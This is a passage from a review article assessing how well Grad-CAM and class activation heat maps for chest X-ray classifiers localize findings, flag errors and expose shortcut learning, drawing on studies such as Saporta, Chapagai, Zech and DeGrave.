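| Lung opacity | 0.559 | 0.424 |
| Consolidation | 0.510 | 0.516 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.376 |

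The rows for pneumothorax and lung lesion come from very few images; the 95% confidence interval for Grad-CAM on pneumothorax runs from 0 to 0.50. The cardiomegaly row may understate the map's performance. As Wienholt and colleagues point out, a radiologist points to the whole enlarged heart, while a network may respond mainly to its edges. A peak just outside the border counts as a miss, even though the enlargement shows at the border.

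Saporta and colleagues also examined what makes a finding hard to mark. In their regressions, Grad-CAM's IoU was 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest, and 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the most compact. Grad-CAM also did worse on irregular shapes. Part of the effect of size comes from how IoU is calculated, but larger findings had better hit rates too. A small pneumothorax is often a thin curved rim of air, so its size, elongation and irregular shape all make it hard to mark.

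Maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident. Across the ten findings, the rank correlation between probability and IoU was 0.29. Some of this correlation may come from the scoring, because the study blanked the map when the probability fell below a chosen level, and a blank map scores 0. With hit rates, which don't have this problem, the correlation was positive for only four of the ten findings. Saporta and colleagues suggest that maps may be safer to use when the network makes a positive prediction with high confidence. They may be right, but a program can display its confidence without a map.

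### Matches that come from the usual position

The heart is in roughly the same place on most chest radiographs, so a map that coloured the lower middle of the chest would score well on cardiomegaly even if it were the same for every patient. Arun and colleagues found that a fixed average mask localized pneumothorax and pneumonia better than Grad-CAM did.

Qiu measured how much of a localization score depends on position by comparing the box drawn around each map with boxes of the same size at a shifted position, a random position and the centre of the image. For each finding, the map's box had to score higher than the best of these three. A box counted as a match if the overlap reached 10%.

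For cardiomegaly, a box sized from the class activation map but not positioned by it matched every time, so Qiu left that finding out. On the seven other findings in ChestX-ray14 that have boxes, class activation maps and Grad-CAM beat the moved boxes on only two to four, depending on the network and the overlap measure. On the Stanford outlines, they beat the moved boxes on two or three of eight to ten findings. Grad-CAM matched 59.8% of the boxes there on average across findings, while the moved boxes matched 60.6%.

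Radiologists beat moved copies of their own boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight findings that Qiu could test, so the task is possible. But Qiu's test is strict, because it picks the best of the three moved boxes after seeing the results, and some findings have only 79 boxes. A map that fails the test for nodules may still carry some information about where a nodule is. On ChestX-ray14, Grad-CAM matched only 13% of the nodule boxes, but the moved boxes missed nearly all of the ones it matched.

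Qiu also gives an example of a method with better overlap but lower faithfulness. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies the class activation map by a second map, which marks places that look unusual compared with 1,000 other radiographs. The second map comes from a network trained without disease labels. PACE beat the moved boxes on four to seven of the seven ChestX-ray14 findings, more than either of the other methods. But when Qiu covered parts of the radiograph and recorded how the classifier's score changed, PACE's maps matched those changes least well of the three. This is hardly surprising, since the network behind the second map had no part in the classification.

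### Right and wrong flags at three sites

Testing whether a map can warn a doctor about a wrong flag requires a measure that also works when there is no finding to outline. Chapagai and colleagues used such a measure in a test of two networks they had trained on ChestX-ray14, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16 transformer. The test used 25,554 radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Stanford, and the two Hanoi hospitals that supplied VinDr-CXR. Each network checked every radiograph for up to 12 findings and made 303,768 decisions in all.

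The thresholds were set on NIH images. Of the DenseNet's flags, 36% were correct at NIH, 53% at Stanford and 43% in Hanoi, and the transformer did slightly worse at every site. Both models therefore produced many wrong flags that a map could have exposed.

In the pointing game, radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888 on 520 Stanford findings, compared with 0.575 for the DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps and 0.381 for the transformer's on the same findings. Over all findings with an outline or box, the DenseNet's hit rate was 0.541 at Stanford, 0.487 at NIH and 0.327 in Hanoi. It was 0.964 for cardiomegaly at NIH but 0.053 for pleural thickening, a thickened lining of the lung, in Hanoi.

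At Stanford, the DenseNet's hit rate rose to 0.687 for the findings it had flagged, as one would hope if correct flags are based on signs of disease. The hit rate for the transformer's maps fell from 0.368 overall to 0.151 for flagged findings.

For the main test, Chapagai and colleagues computed the anatomical enrichment of each map, E:

E = (share of the map inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

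A separate network outlined the lungs and heart, and the chest region is a slightly enlarged shape around both. If this region covers half the image and contains 80% of the map, E is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, which is about the median for the DenseNet's flags. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. A hospital could calculate E for every flag, because the calculation doesn't require knowing the right answer.

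They then calculated an AUROC for how well E ranks correct flags above incorrect ones. For comparison, they did the same with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold.

| Site | DenseNet, enrichment | DenseNet, confidence | Transformer, enrichment | Transformer, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.524 | 0.660 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.536 | 0.656 |
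| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Confidence is a modest guide to whether a flag is correct, but enrichment did worse in all six comparisons and was close to guessing in five. The maps of wrong flags also lie on the chest. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags, right or wrong, had an enrichment below 1. When a network wrongly flags an effusion with high confidence, it is responding strongly to something in the radiograph, usually in the chest.

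In Hanoi, 57% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have lowered that to 42%, while keeping only the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it to 50%. At NIH, choosing half by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

Enrichment added little or nothing to a formula that already included confidence. It could have helped, because with average pooling the score contains the sum of the map but not the location of the evidence, and for flags enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence. Chapagai and colleagues fitted a formula on half of the NIH test patients that combined confidence with the agreement between the outputs for a radiograph and its mirror image, and then added enrichment. The AUROC for flags changed by between −0.023 and +0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network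 at any site.

The drop of 0.023 came from the DenseNet in Hanoi. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the formula gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right, so the formula wrongly counted a well-placed map against them. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two sites, so Grad-CAM was not the cause. Refitting the formula with labels from Hanoi corrected the sign, but the gain was still too small to distinguish from zero.

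The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. At NIH, the DenseNet's cardiomegaly flags had a median enrichment of 1.94, while its flags for infiltration, a hazy shadow in the lung, had 1.44. Concentrated maps will therefore go with right flags at a hospital where most cardiomegaly flags are right, and with wrong flags at one where most are wrong. This can happen even if the map doesn't help to tell right cardiomegaly flags from wrong ones. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding and one site at a time, the DenseNet's enrichment beat guessing in only 3 of 20 cases, and the transformer's in none of 23.

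Maps carried more information about findings that the DenseNet missed. Among decisions without a flag, missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives, because the evidence for many of them was strong but fell just below the threshold. Confidence already captured most of this information. With formulas refitted to labels from Stanford, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for detecting missed findings by 0.030 for the DenseNet and 0.052 for the transformer. A product that draws maps only for flagged findings would not give doctors this benefit.

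Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that enrichment is only one way to summarize a map. It can't distinguish a patch on the correct lobe from one on the wrong lobe, and a radiologist might notice a suspicious shape or position that enrichment doesn't capture. They did not run a reader study, so their results do not show how radiologists would interpret these maps. Some of the flags counted as wrong at NIH may have been right, because its labels come from reports. The results from Stanford and Hanoi, where radiologists set the labels, are more reliable, although Stanford had few examples of some findings.

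### Maps that mark a real abnormality under the wrong name

Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, compared maps with boxes around individual abnormalities, a much smaller area than the whole chest. They used 15,000 VinDr-CXR images, three networks, and boxes that at least two of three radiologists agreed on. They made the maps with integrated gradients, so the results are only indirect evidence about class activation maps.

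Even when its prediction was correct, the best of the three networks had only about 15% of its map inside the boxes. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. A doctor checking a flag for pneumonia could therefore find a clear abnormality in the highlighted area that is really an effusion, and checking the location would make the wrong label more convincing.

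A map can also mark an abnormality that the network does not report. Zain and colleagues found this in 51% of the findings missed by one network, a transformer, and classed these misses as "attentive" rather than "blind". They conclude that overlap with a radiologist's box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

### How much a plausible map should change a doctor's mind

To see what such results mean for one flag, suppose a program raises 1,000 flags and 36% of them are right, close to the DenseNet's figure at NIH. Suppose also that a doctor finds the map plausible for 90% of the right flags and 88% of the wrong ones (both of these percentages are invented).

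| | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible map | 324 | 563 | 36.5% |
| Implausible map | 36 | 77 | 32% |
| All | 360 | 640 | 36% |

A plausible map raises the chance that a flag is correct from 36% to 36.5%. An implausible map lowers it to 32%, but a doctor who rejected all 113 flags with implausible maps would discard 36 correct ones. A plausible map would raise the chance to 50% if only about 51% of the incorrect flags had one.

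The benefit depends on the difference between the two rates, however high the first is. A paper that shows maps only for correct outputs, as CheXNet did, gives readers some idea of the 90% rate but no information about the 88% rate for incorrect outputs.

### Training a network to match the boxes

Developers can also improve the match directly. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, added a penalty to the training of four networks on VinDr-CXR. For each finding that is present, the software draws a Grad-CAM map, keeps the cells with at least half of the maximum value, and calculates how much of their total value lies outside the radiologists' boxes for that finding. Training then minimizes

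total loss = classification loss + α · (average share outside the boxes)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0, training is ordinary. With α = 1, the results on the test images changed as follows:

| Network | Share of map inside the boxes | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 | 0.140 → 0.625 | 0.690 → 0.692 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.052 → 0.551 | 0.617 → 0.654 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.060 → 0.403 | 0.632 → 0.618 |
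| Swin-B | 0.095 → 0.570 | 0.683 → 0.699 |

The maps improved greatly, but classification improved only a little for some networks and got worse for one. Faruqui and Dubey trained each version only once, so changes of 0.01 or 0.02 in the F1 score could be chance. In the clearest case, the EfficientNet, more than four times as much of the map lay inside the boxes, but the flags were hardly any better. Someone who compared the two versions by their heat maps would greatly overestimate the difference in how well they classify.

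In an earlier study, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each of seven findings. In their pleural effusion example, the penalty lowered peak accuracy by about 1%. Stronger penalties put a larger share of the map inside the boxes but left more boxes without any marked area. If a patient has several abnormal areas, a network can satisfy such a penalty by concentrating the map on one of them.

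A network has to learn at least roughly where the finding is to put its evidence inside the box on a new radiograph. But the penalty applies to the cells of the grid, so the network could in principle still use information from elsewhere in the radiograph, as long as the response appears in a cell under the box. Faruqui and Dubey themselves warn that a better match with the boxes does not establish faithfulness.

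Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, found little support for one hope behind this kind of training, that a network that uses the right region will perform better on new data. They had started with that assumption. In one experiment, 90% of the training radiographs with an enlarged heart came from one hospital, and the test images reversed this pattern. An ordinary ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.70 on the test images, and its gradient maps had an IoU of 0.40 with the intended region. The best AUROC, 0.77, came from a network trained on images with the pixels outside that region shuffled, and its IoU was 0.38. Another method, ActDiff, raised the IoU to 0.62 but the AUROC only to 0.73.

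A second experiment used pneumonia and varied the direction from which the X-rays passed through the chest. The network with the best AUROC, 0.68, had an IoU of 0.08, below the ordinary network's 0.10. The network with the best IoU, 0.17, had an AUROC of 0.49, which is no better than chance. Viviano and colleagues used small datasets with extreme differences between training and test images, and the intended region for the heart was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. Their results show that maps or performance on new data can improve without the other, though they don't prove that the two never improve together.

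### When the misplaced map is the accurate one

A map that misses the finding may still accurately show what a poor model relied on. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures entirely from a letter on the film, because every radiograph with a fracture has an "R" and every other one has an "L". Suppose one explanation method highlights the letter and another highlights bones at random. The second will sometimes mark a fracture and the first never will, so a localization test would give the second method a higher score even though it misrepresents how the network works.

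A low hit rate can therefore come from the network, the map method or both, and Saporta and colleagues concede that their benchmark cannot separate these causes. Wienholt and colleagues built a network, MedicalPatchNet, that helps with this problem. It cuts a radiograph into 64 squares, classifies each square using only that square's pixels, and averages the 64 scores. A map of those scores shows exactly how much each square contributed.

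MedicalPatchNet classified the ten findings about as well as the ordinary EfficientNetV2-S, with average AUROCs of 0.907 and 0.908. Its maps, which are accurate by design, had a hit rate of 0.485, compared with 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the ordinary network and 0.814 for the radiologists. Part of the gap with the radiologists may come from the measure, as with the edges of the heart, and part from networks that respond to something other than the finding. Since MedicalPatchNet is a different network, its maps can't show which of the EfficientNet's misses Grad-CAM caused.

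The distinction matters to a developer, who would retrain the network in one case and change the map method in the other. Either way, a patch in the wrong place doesn't help a doctor find a nodule on a radiograph.

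## What maps reveal about shortcuts, and which shortcuts they miss

A misplaced patch on a heat map can help a developer because it may show that the network has learned a shortcut. The best argument for heat maps is that they can reveal such faults before a classifier reaches patients, since ordinary accuracy tests often miss them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that test images often contain the same misleading correlations as the training images. If every pneumonia radiograph in a collection carries a certain marker, a network that relies only on the marker will do very well on the test.

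### A pneumonia classifier that used the hospital

The best-known example comes from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained a DenseNet-121 on radiographs from NIH and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. A program that ranked the images only by hospital would get an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test set.

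| Test images | AUROC of the network |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai combined | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University, not used in training | 0.815 |

The network did much better on the mixture than on either hospital alone, where recognizing the hospital does not help. At Indiana, its AUROC fell to 0.815.

To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only their split between the hospitals changed. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the two hospitals' images but dropped to 0.641 at Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but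 the experiment is still strong evidence, obtained without a heat map, that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues made the study's heat maps with a different network, which they had trained to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Its average map for NIH was especially strong in the corners, and maps of single radiographs highlighted a metal token that technicians use to mark left or right. These maps show how a network can recognize a hospital, but they don't show that the pneumonia classifier used the token. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* overlooks this distinction when it describes a pneumonia model that based its predictions on hospital-specific markers.

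The token was only part of the evidence. Zech and colleagues applied the last layer to each of the 49 cells separately, and on average 35.7 of them gave a probability of at least 95% that the image came from NIH. Some of these cells may have had receptive fields large enough to include the token. But they think the network could also use subtle differences in how hospitals take, process or compress images. To make the token stand out, they had to subtract the average from each map, which removed the evidence spread across the rest of the image. A developer who saw only the finished map might have covered the tokens and assumed that this fixed the problem.

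Another network distinguished portable radiographs taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The emergency department used a different make of scanner, whose images the hospital's system stored with inverted colours, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the radiographs themselves.

### How researchers traced a COVID-19 shortcut

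Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained COVID-19 classifiers on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from ChestX-ray14. The network did well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. A network trained on the Spanish images, where both classes came from the same region, also did much worse on the first dataset.

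This loss suggested a shortcut but did not identify it. DeGrave and colleagues looked for it in three ways.

They first drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, an extension of integrated gradients. They did not use class activation maps. The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left and right markers, arrows, the image edges and the shoulders.

Next, they trained an image generator to make negative radiographs look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, as real disease would, but also the markers and the brightness of the borders. The generator learned from the images and not from the classifier, so its changes show only how the two groups of images differ. But the classifier reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class, which suggests that the changes included most of what the classifier used.

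Finally, they edited radiographs by hand. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative image lowered the positive one's class score by 5.63 and raised the negative one's by 13.85, which is enough to take a probability from 0.001 to 0.999. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None changed the positive image's score more than the marker swap did, and only four changed the negative image's score more. In another radiograph, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the score by 6.57.

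The maps suggested what to test, and editing the radiographs showed that markers and shoulders could change the classifier's output. Each edit used only one or two radiographs, so the results don't show how often markers determined the output.

DeGrave and colleagues also give a reason to use explanations even when a classifier passes a test at another hospital. Networks could recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays in both of the study's datasets. If one of these is related to COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network can use it as a shortcut without losing accuracy. Testing at the second hospital would then not reveal the shortcut, though a map might.

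### Which shortcuts a map can show

Whether a map can reveal a shortcut depends largely on where the shortcut is in the image. A marker in the corner is the easiest to spot, because nothing there can be a sign of pneumonia or COVID-19. If the map highlights a letter, even a developer with no medical training can see that there is a problem.

A chest drain is a much harder shortcut for a map to expose, because doctors insert it on the same side as the pneumothorax it treats. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Patients without a drain are often the ones who most need a diagnosis, and Zech and colleagues warn that such a classifier could miss a pneumothorax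 in an emergency department because nobody has inserted a drain yet. A map of this network could colour the correct side of the chest because of the drain, and with cells 5 cm wide, the reader might not be able to tell whether the colour belongs to the drain or to the edge of the lung.

Measuring accuracy separately with and without drains exposes the problem better than a map does, but it requires labels for which images contain drains. For images without a pneumothorax, Pedersen and colleagues used drain labels that another network had generated. They checked five images by eye and found drains in three that the labels described as drain-free. The size of the effect also varies between networks. For MedCLIP, a network trained on radiographs and medical text, they measured an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

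Other shortcuts have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "detective" networks to check collections of COVID-19 radiographs for differences in properties such as sharpness and contrast. In the public collection COVIDx, both properties distinguished positive from negative images, so a classifier could use them without learning anything about the lungs. Three collections curated by medical professionals showed no such differences.

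A class activation map can highlight only the lung even when the classifier relies mostly on the sharpness of the image. Suppose sharpness adds 2 to each of the map's 49 cells, and a faint sign of disease adds 1 to a single cell over the lung. That cell is then 3 and the rest are 2, so sharpness contributes 98 of the map's total of 99. If the software divides each value by the maximum, the whole image is coloured, which might make a developer suspicious. If it first subtracts the minimum, the map shows one red patch over the lung on a blue background.

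### Tests with planted shortcuts

Nobody knows everything a network relies on, so it is hard to say how many shortcuts the maps miss. Several teams have therefore planted shortcuts and checked whether explanations reveal them.

Viviano and colleagues did this in their experiments that linked disease to the hospital or the X-ray direction and reversed the link in the test images. They measured only the overlap with the intended region, so no person had to spot the shortcut. Ordinary networks trained with and without the link had these results, using gradient maps:

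| Training images | AUROC | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, no link with hospital | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Enlarged heart, linked with hospital | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Pneumonia, no link with X-ray direction | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia, linked with X-ray direction | 0.20 | 0.10 |

An AUROC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, so this network must have relied heavily on the direction of the X-rays. Yet the overlap, already poor at 0.17, fell only to 0.10. If a developer had no unbiased network for comparison, the overlap would have given them little reason to suspect a shortcut. The average of 500 maps was more informative, showing that the biased network relied more on the shoulders and abdomen than the unbiased one did.

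Viviano and colleagues also made simple drawings in which the network had to count crosses, but a small shape near a bottom corner gave away the answer. For these drawings, better maps did go with better performance on the test images. This fits the idea that maps work best when the shortcut has its own fixed location. They suggest that the cause of poor performance on new data may not always have a location in the image.

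In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) added visible objects to between 20% and 100% of the CheXpert radiographs that showed an enlarged heart. The objects were a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanting dark area at the bottom. The test images had the same objects in the same proportion, so the classifier's AUROC rose as the shortcut became more common, and reached almost 1 at 100%.

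Sun and colleagues measured what share of the planted pixels fell within the top 10% of each map. They used only images where adding or removing the object changed the classifier's answer, so a good map should have marked it. The best of the six methods were SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of the image contributes to the output, and Attri-Net, a network that first makes a map for each disease and then classifies from the maps. SHAP did extremely well with the tag but poorly with the lines. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation performed poorly, and guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the network had learned the shortcut. Sun and colleagues did not test whether people would notice the objects on the maps, but they call for such experiments.

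Both tests require the researcher to know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the developer doesn't know. In one task, networks estimated a child's stage of development from a radiograph of the hand. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one age group. They checked that adding the same signal to other images made the network choose that group in more than 85% of cases. They then compared maps using SSIM, a similarity measure on which 1 means identical. The ranges below cover plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The researchers did not test class activation maps.

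| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network's map and an ideal map of the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Biased and normal networks, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Biased and normal networks, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they did not reveal the blur even when the researchers knew about it. The second row represents a developer who has only images without the signal, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert this developer. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 in that row, which they count as weak similarity, so the maps of the biased and normal networks did differ. But the developer would not have a normal network to compare with, and two networks can have different maps for many reasons.

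Maps can also suggest a shortcut that the network doesn't use. The researchers added the tag to an image and gave it to a normal network, which ignored the tag. The maps still resembled the ideal map of the tag, with scores between 0.46 and 0.61. A bright tag is therefore a reason to test the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping markers, but not proof of a shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps of a biased network gave it a median rating of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible shortcuts. Those who saw only the predictions gave it a median of 4. The maps may have made people more cautious, but they did not lead them to reject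 the network. The only group that rejected it had received a warning and used a method that directly tests a named concept, such as the tag. Their median rating was 2.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a possible reason for such results. It found that explanations often contain a lot of information about whether a network depends on a planted signal, but in a form people often can't see.

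### Newer tests, and maps pooled over many images

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, describes a small test of Grad-CAM with ordinary photographs. The network had learned that a white square in the corner means "automobile". Grad-CAM's peak fell on that corner in 100% of the photographs with the square and 92% of those without it. For a plain gradient map, the figures were 96% and 56%.

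The textbook reasonably counts the 92% in Grad-CAM's favour, since the method could warn a developer who has only clean images. The result is more hopeful than the one Adebayo and colleagues found. But a map that looks the same with and without the square can't show whether the square affected a particular answer.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested a shortcut that is harder to see. They trained one network on 10,000 CheXpert images in which nearly all the women and almost none of the men had a pleural effusion. They then trained a second network to detect effusion from a balanced set of images and a third to recognize the patient's sex.

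Achara and colleagues drew Grad-CAM maps of the test images for a biased network, a balanced network and a sex classifier. They divided each map into blocks, ranked the blocks by importance, and took each block's median rank over all the images to get one profile per network. If the biased network had learned to use sex, its profile should resemble the sex classifier's even after accounting for the balanced network's profile. The correlation between the two, adjusted in this way, was about 0.91 for a ResNet-50 and 0.79 for an Inception v3, and it moved towards 0 as the training images were made more balanced. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM maps contain information about a diffuse shortcut, even if a person could not find it in any single map.

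The method has a price, however. The developer must suspect the attribute beforehand, have labels for it and train two extra networks.

Achara and colleagues also tried to predict the patient's sex from the networks' internal features. For the ResNet-50, this worked almost as well with the balanced network (AUROC 0.909) as with the biased one (0.924). A network can therefore contain information that it hardly uses for its answer. For the same reason, when Zech and colleagues showed that a network could identify the hospital, this was not enough to prove that their pneumonia classifier used that information.

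### Many maps for a developer, one for a doctor

A developer can collect maps from hundreds of images, compare them with maps from another network, and edit the radiographs to test a suspicion. *ExSum* (2022) notes that saying a model relies on a shortcut is a general claim, for example that it will probably focus on a watermark in any image that has one. Supporting such a claim takes many maps. *RoentMod* (2025) criticizes heat maps because experts have to review large sets of them by hand, and proposes editing the images instead. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) investigates whether summaries of where shortcuts appear across many images can help with such audits. Developers can also look for problems before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that checks large collections and picks out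 images for people to review.

A doctor usually sees one map, for one patient. Suppose a classifier's map peaks on a marker in one image out of ten. A developer who looks at 50 maps has a 99.5% chance of seeing this at least once. A doctor who looks at one map has a 90% chance of not seeing it, and may take that as a sign that the classifier works properly.

If the colour falls on a marker, the doctor has good reason to check that flag with extra care, though it takes reader studies to show whether doctors do. But many wrong flags will not come with this warning. In the test by Chapagai and colleagues, nearly all of the DenseNet's maps concentrated on the chest, whether the flag was right or wrong.

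## The difference between where the evidence lies and why the answer is right

Suppose a classifier flags pneumonia, and its class activation map is faithful, correctly aligned and centred on a white area in the right lower lung that any radiologist would notice. The map shows the doctor where the classifier's evidence lies, but not what the classifier identified there, why that supports pneumonia, or whether the patient has pneumonia.

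### One opacity with several readings

Radiologists call such a white area an opacity. The term means only that something there absorbs more X-rays than air does. Pus in the air spaces has this effect, as do a collapsed part of the lung, a tumour and an old scar. Because a radiograph flattens the chest, a blood vessel that points towards the viewer or a place where two ribs cross can also look like a small opacity. A map could mark any of these with the same patch.

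To choose between the main candidates, radiologists use signs that often lie outside the opacity.

| Reading | Signs that favour it | Where the reader finds them |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Air-filled airways running through the white area, a lung of normal volume, fever | The opacity, the rest of the chest, the patient's record |
| Atelectasis | A shifted fissure (the boundary between two lobes), a raised diaphragm, a heart pulled towards the opacity | Mostly beside the opacity or further away |
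| Tumour | A rounded or spiky border, a smaller opacity in the same place on an older radiograph | The edge of the opacity, the older radiograph |

The readings can overlap, since a tumour that blocks an airway can cause a collapse or an infection behind it.

A radiologist might explain a diagnosis of pneumonia by saying that the right lower lobe is white with air-filled airways running through it, that the fissure and diaphragm are in their normal positions, and that the area was clear a week ago. The airways favour pneumonia, the normal positions count against a collapse, and last week's clear image counts against a tumour, which rarely grows that fast. A colleague can check each statement and knows what would follow if one were false. For example, a raised diaphragm would make a collapse more likely.

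The map contains only "right lower lung" out of all this. A classifier that receives a single image does not have last week's radiograph or the patient's temperature, so its map cannot include them. The normal diaphragm is in the image, but the map does not mark it if it has no effect on the score.

### Different evidence, same map

The formula for the map shows why a patch cannot reveal which features counted. Suppose three channels respond in the cell over the opacity, one to whiteness, one to air-filled airways and one to a shifted fissure. (The labels and numbers are invented.)

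| | Whiteness | Airways | Shifted fissure | Pneumonia map | Atelectasis map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for pneumonia | 1 | 1 | −1 | | |
| Weight for atelectasis | 1 | 0 | 2 | | |
| First patient's responses | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Second patient's responses | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

Both patients have an 8 in this cell of the pneumonia map. In the first patient, the airways contributed to the 8. In the second, the network found no such airways and found a shifted fissure, but the opacity was so white that the total was the same. The second patient's atelectasis map has a 14 in this cell, so the evidence for a collapse is much stronger than for pneumonia, but a doctor who sees only the pneumonia map can't tell this.

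Software could subtract one map from the other to show which finding the evidence favours. The cell's value would then be 8 − 6 = 2 for the first patient and 8 − 14 = −6 for the second. This would help a doctor choose between the two findings. But the doctor still couldn't tell from the 2 that airways made the difference, and the subtraction only works for findings that the classifier scores.

A high probability doesn't show why the answer is right either. With average pooling, the class score determines the sum of the map's values, so the map for a confident error contains as much total evidence as the map for an equally confident correct answer. This is one reason the maps for wrongly flagged radiographs so often look plausible.

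### How readers supply the missing reason

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known case against relying on such explanations in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that a heat map marks a place without giving the reason for the output, and that people tend to supply their own reasons. They see careful testing of the model as a more direct safeguard than an explanation of each output.

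When the map highlights the opacity in the right lower lung, a doctor who expects pneumonia may notice the airways under the red patch and assume the network used them. A doctor worried about cancer may notice the opacity's border instead. Each can see the map as support for their own reading, although the network may have used neither feature. The network and the doctor then appear to have reached the same conclusion for the same reason, when only the doctor supplied that reason.

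Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a news article about Ghassemi's research, reports that people find explainable AI more trustworthy even when it is less accurate. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* describes a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who use "ersatz understanding" for the false impression of understanding a model better after seeing a post hoc explanation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, warns that clinicians may infer a nonexistent mechanism from a heat map, especially when the map fits their clinical intuition.

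These arguments show that doctors could make this mistake, but reader studies are needed to measure how often they do. A doctor who knows that the map shows only a location could use it without assuming anything about the reason for the answer.

### Networks that compare the image with examples

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also objects to explaining a model after the fact, but proposes a different remedy, which is to use models that people can interpret from the start. One of Rudin's examples is a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, and Rudin criticizes papers that show maps only for the correct label.

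Rudin also argues that explanations made afterwards can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be the model itself. This is less of a problem for a class activation map on a network with average pooling, since the map exactly reproduces the last step of the computation. But the husky example still applies, because even though the network has separate weights for pneumonia and atelectasis, their maps will look alike if its scores for both depend mostly on whiteness.

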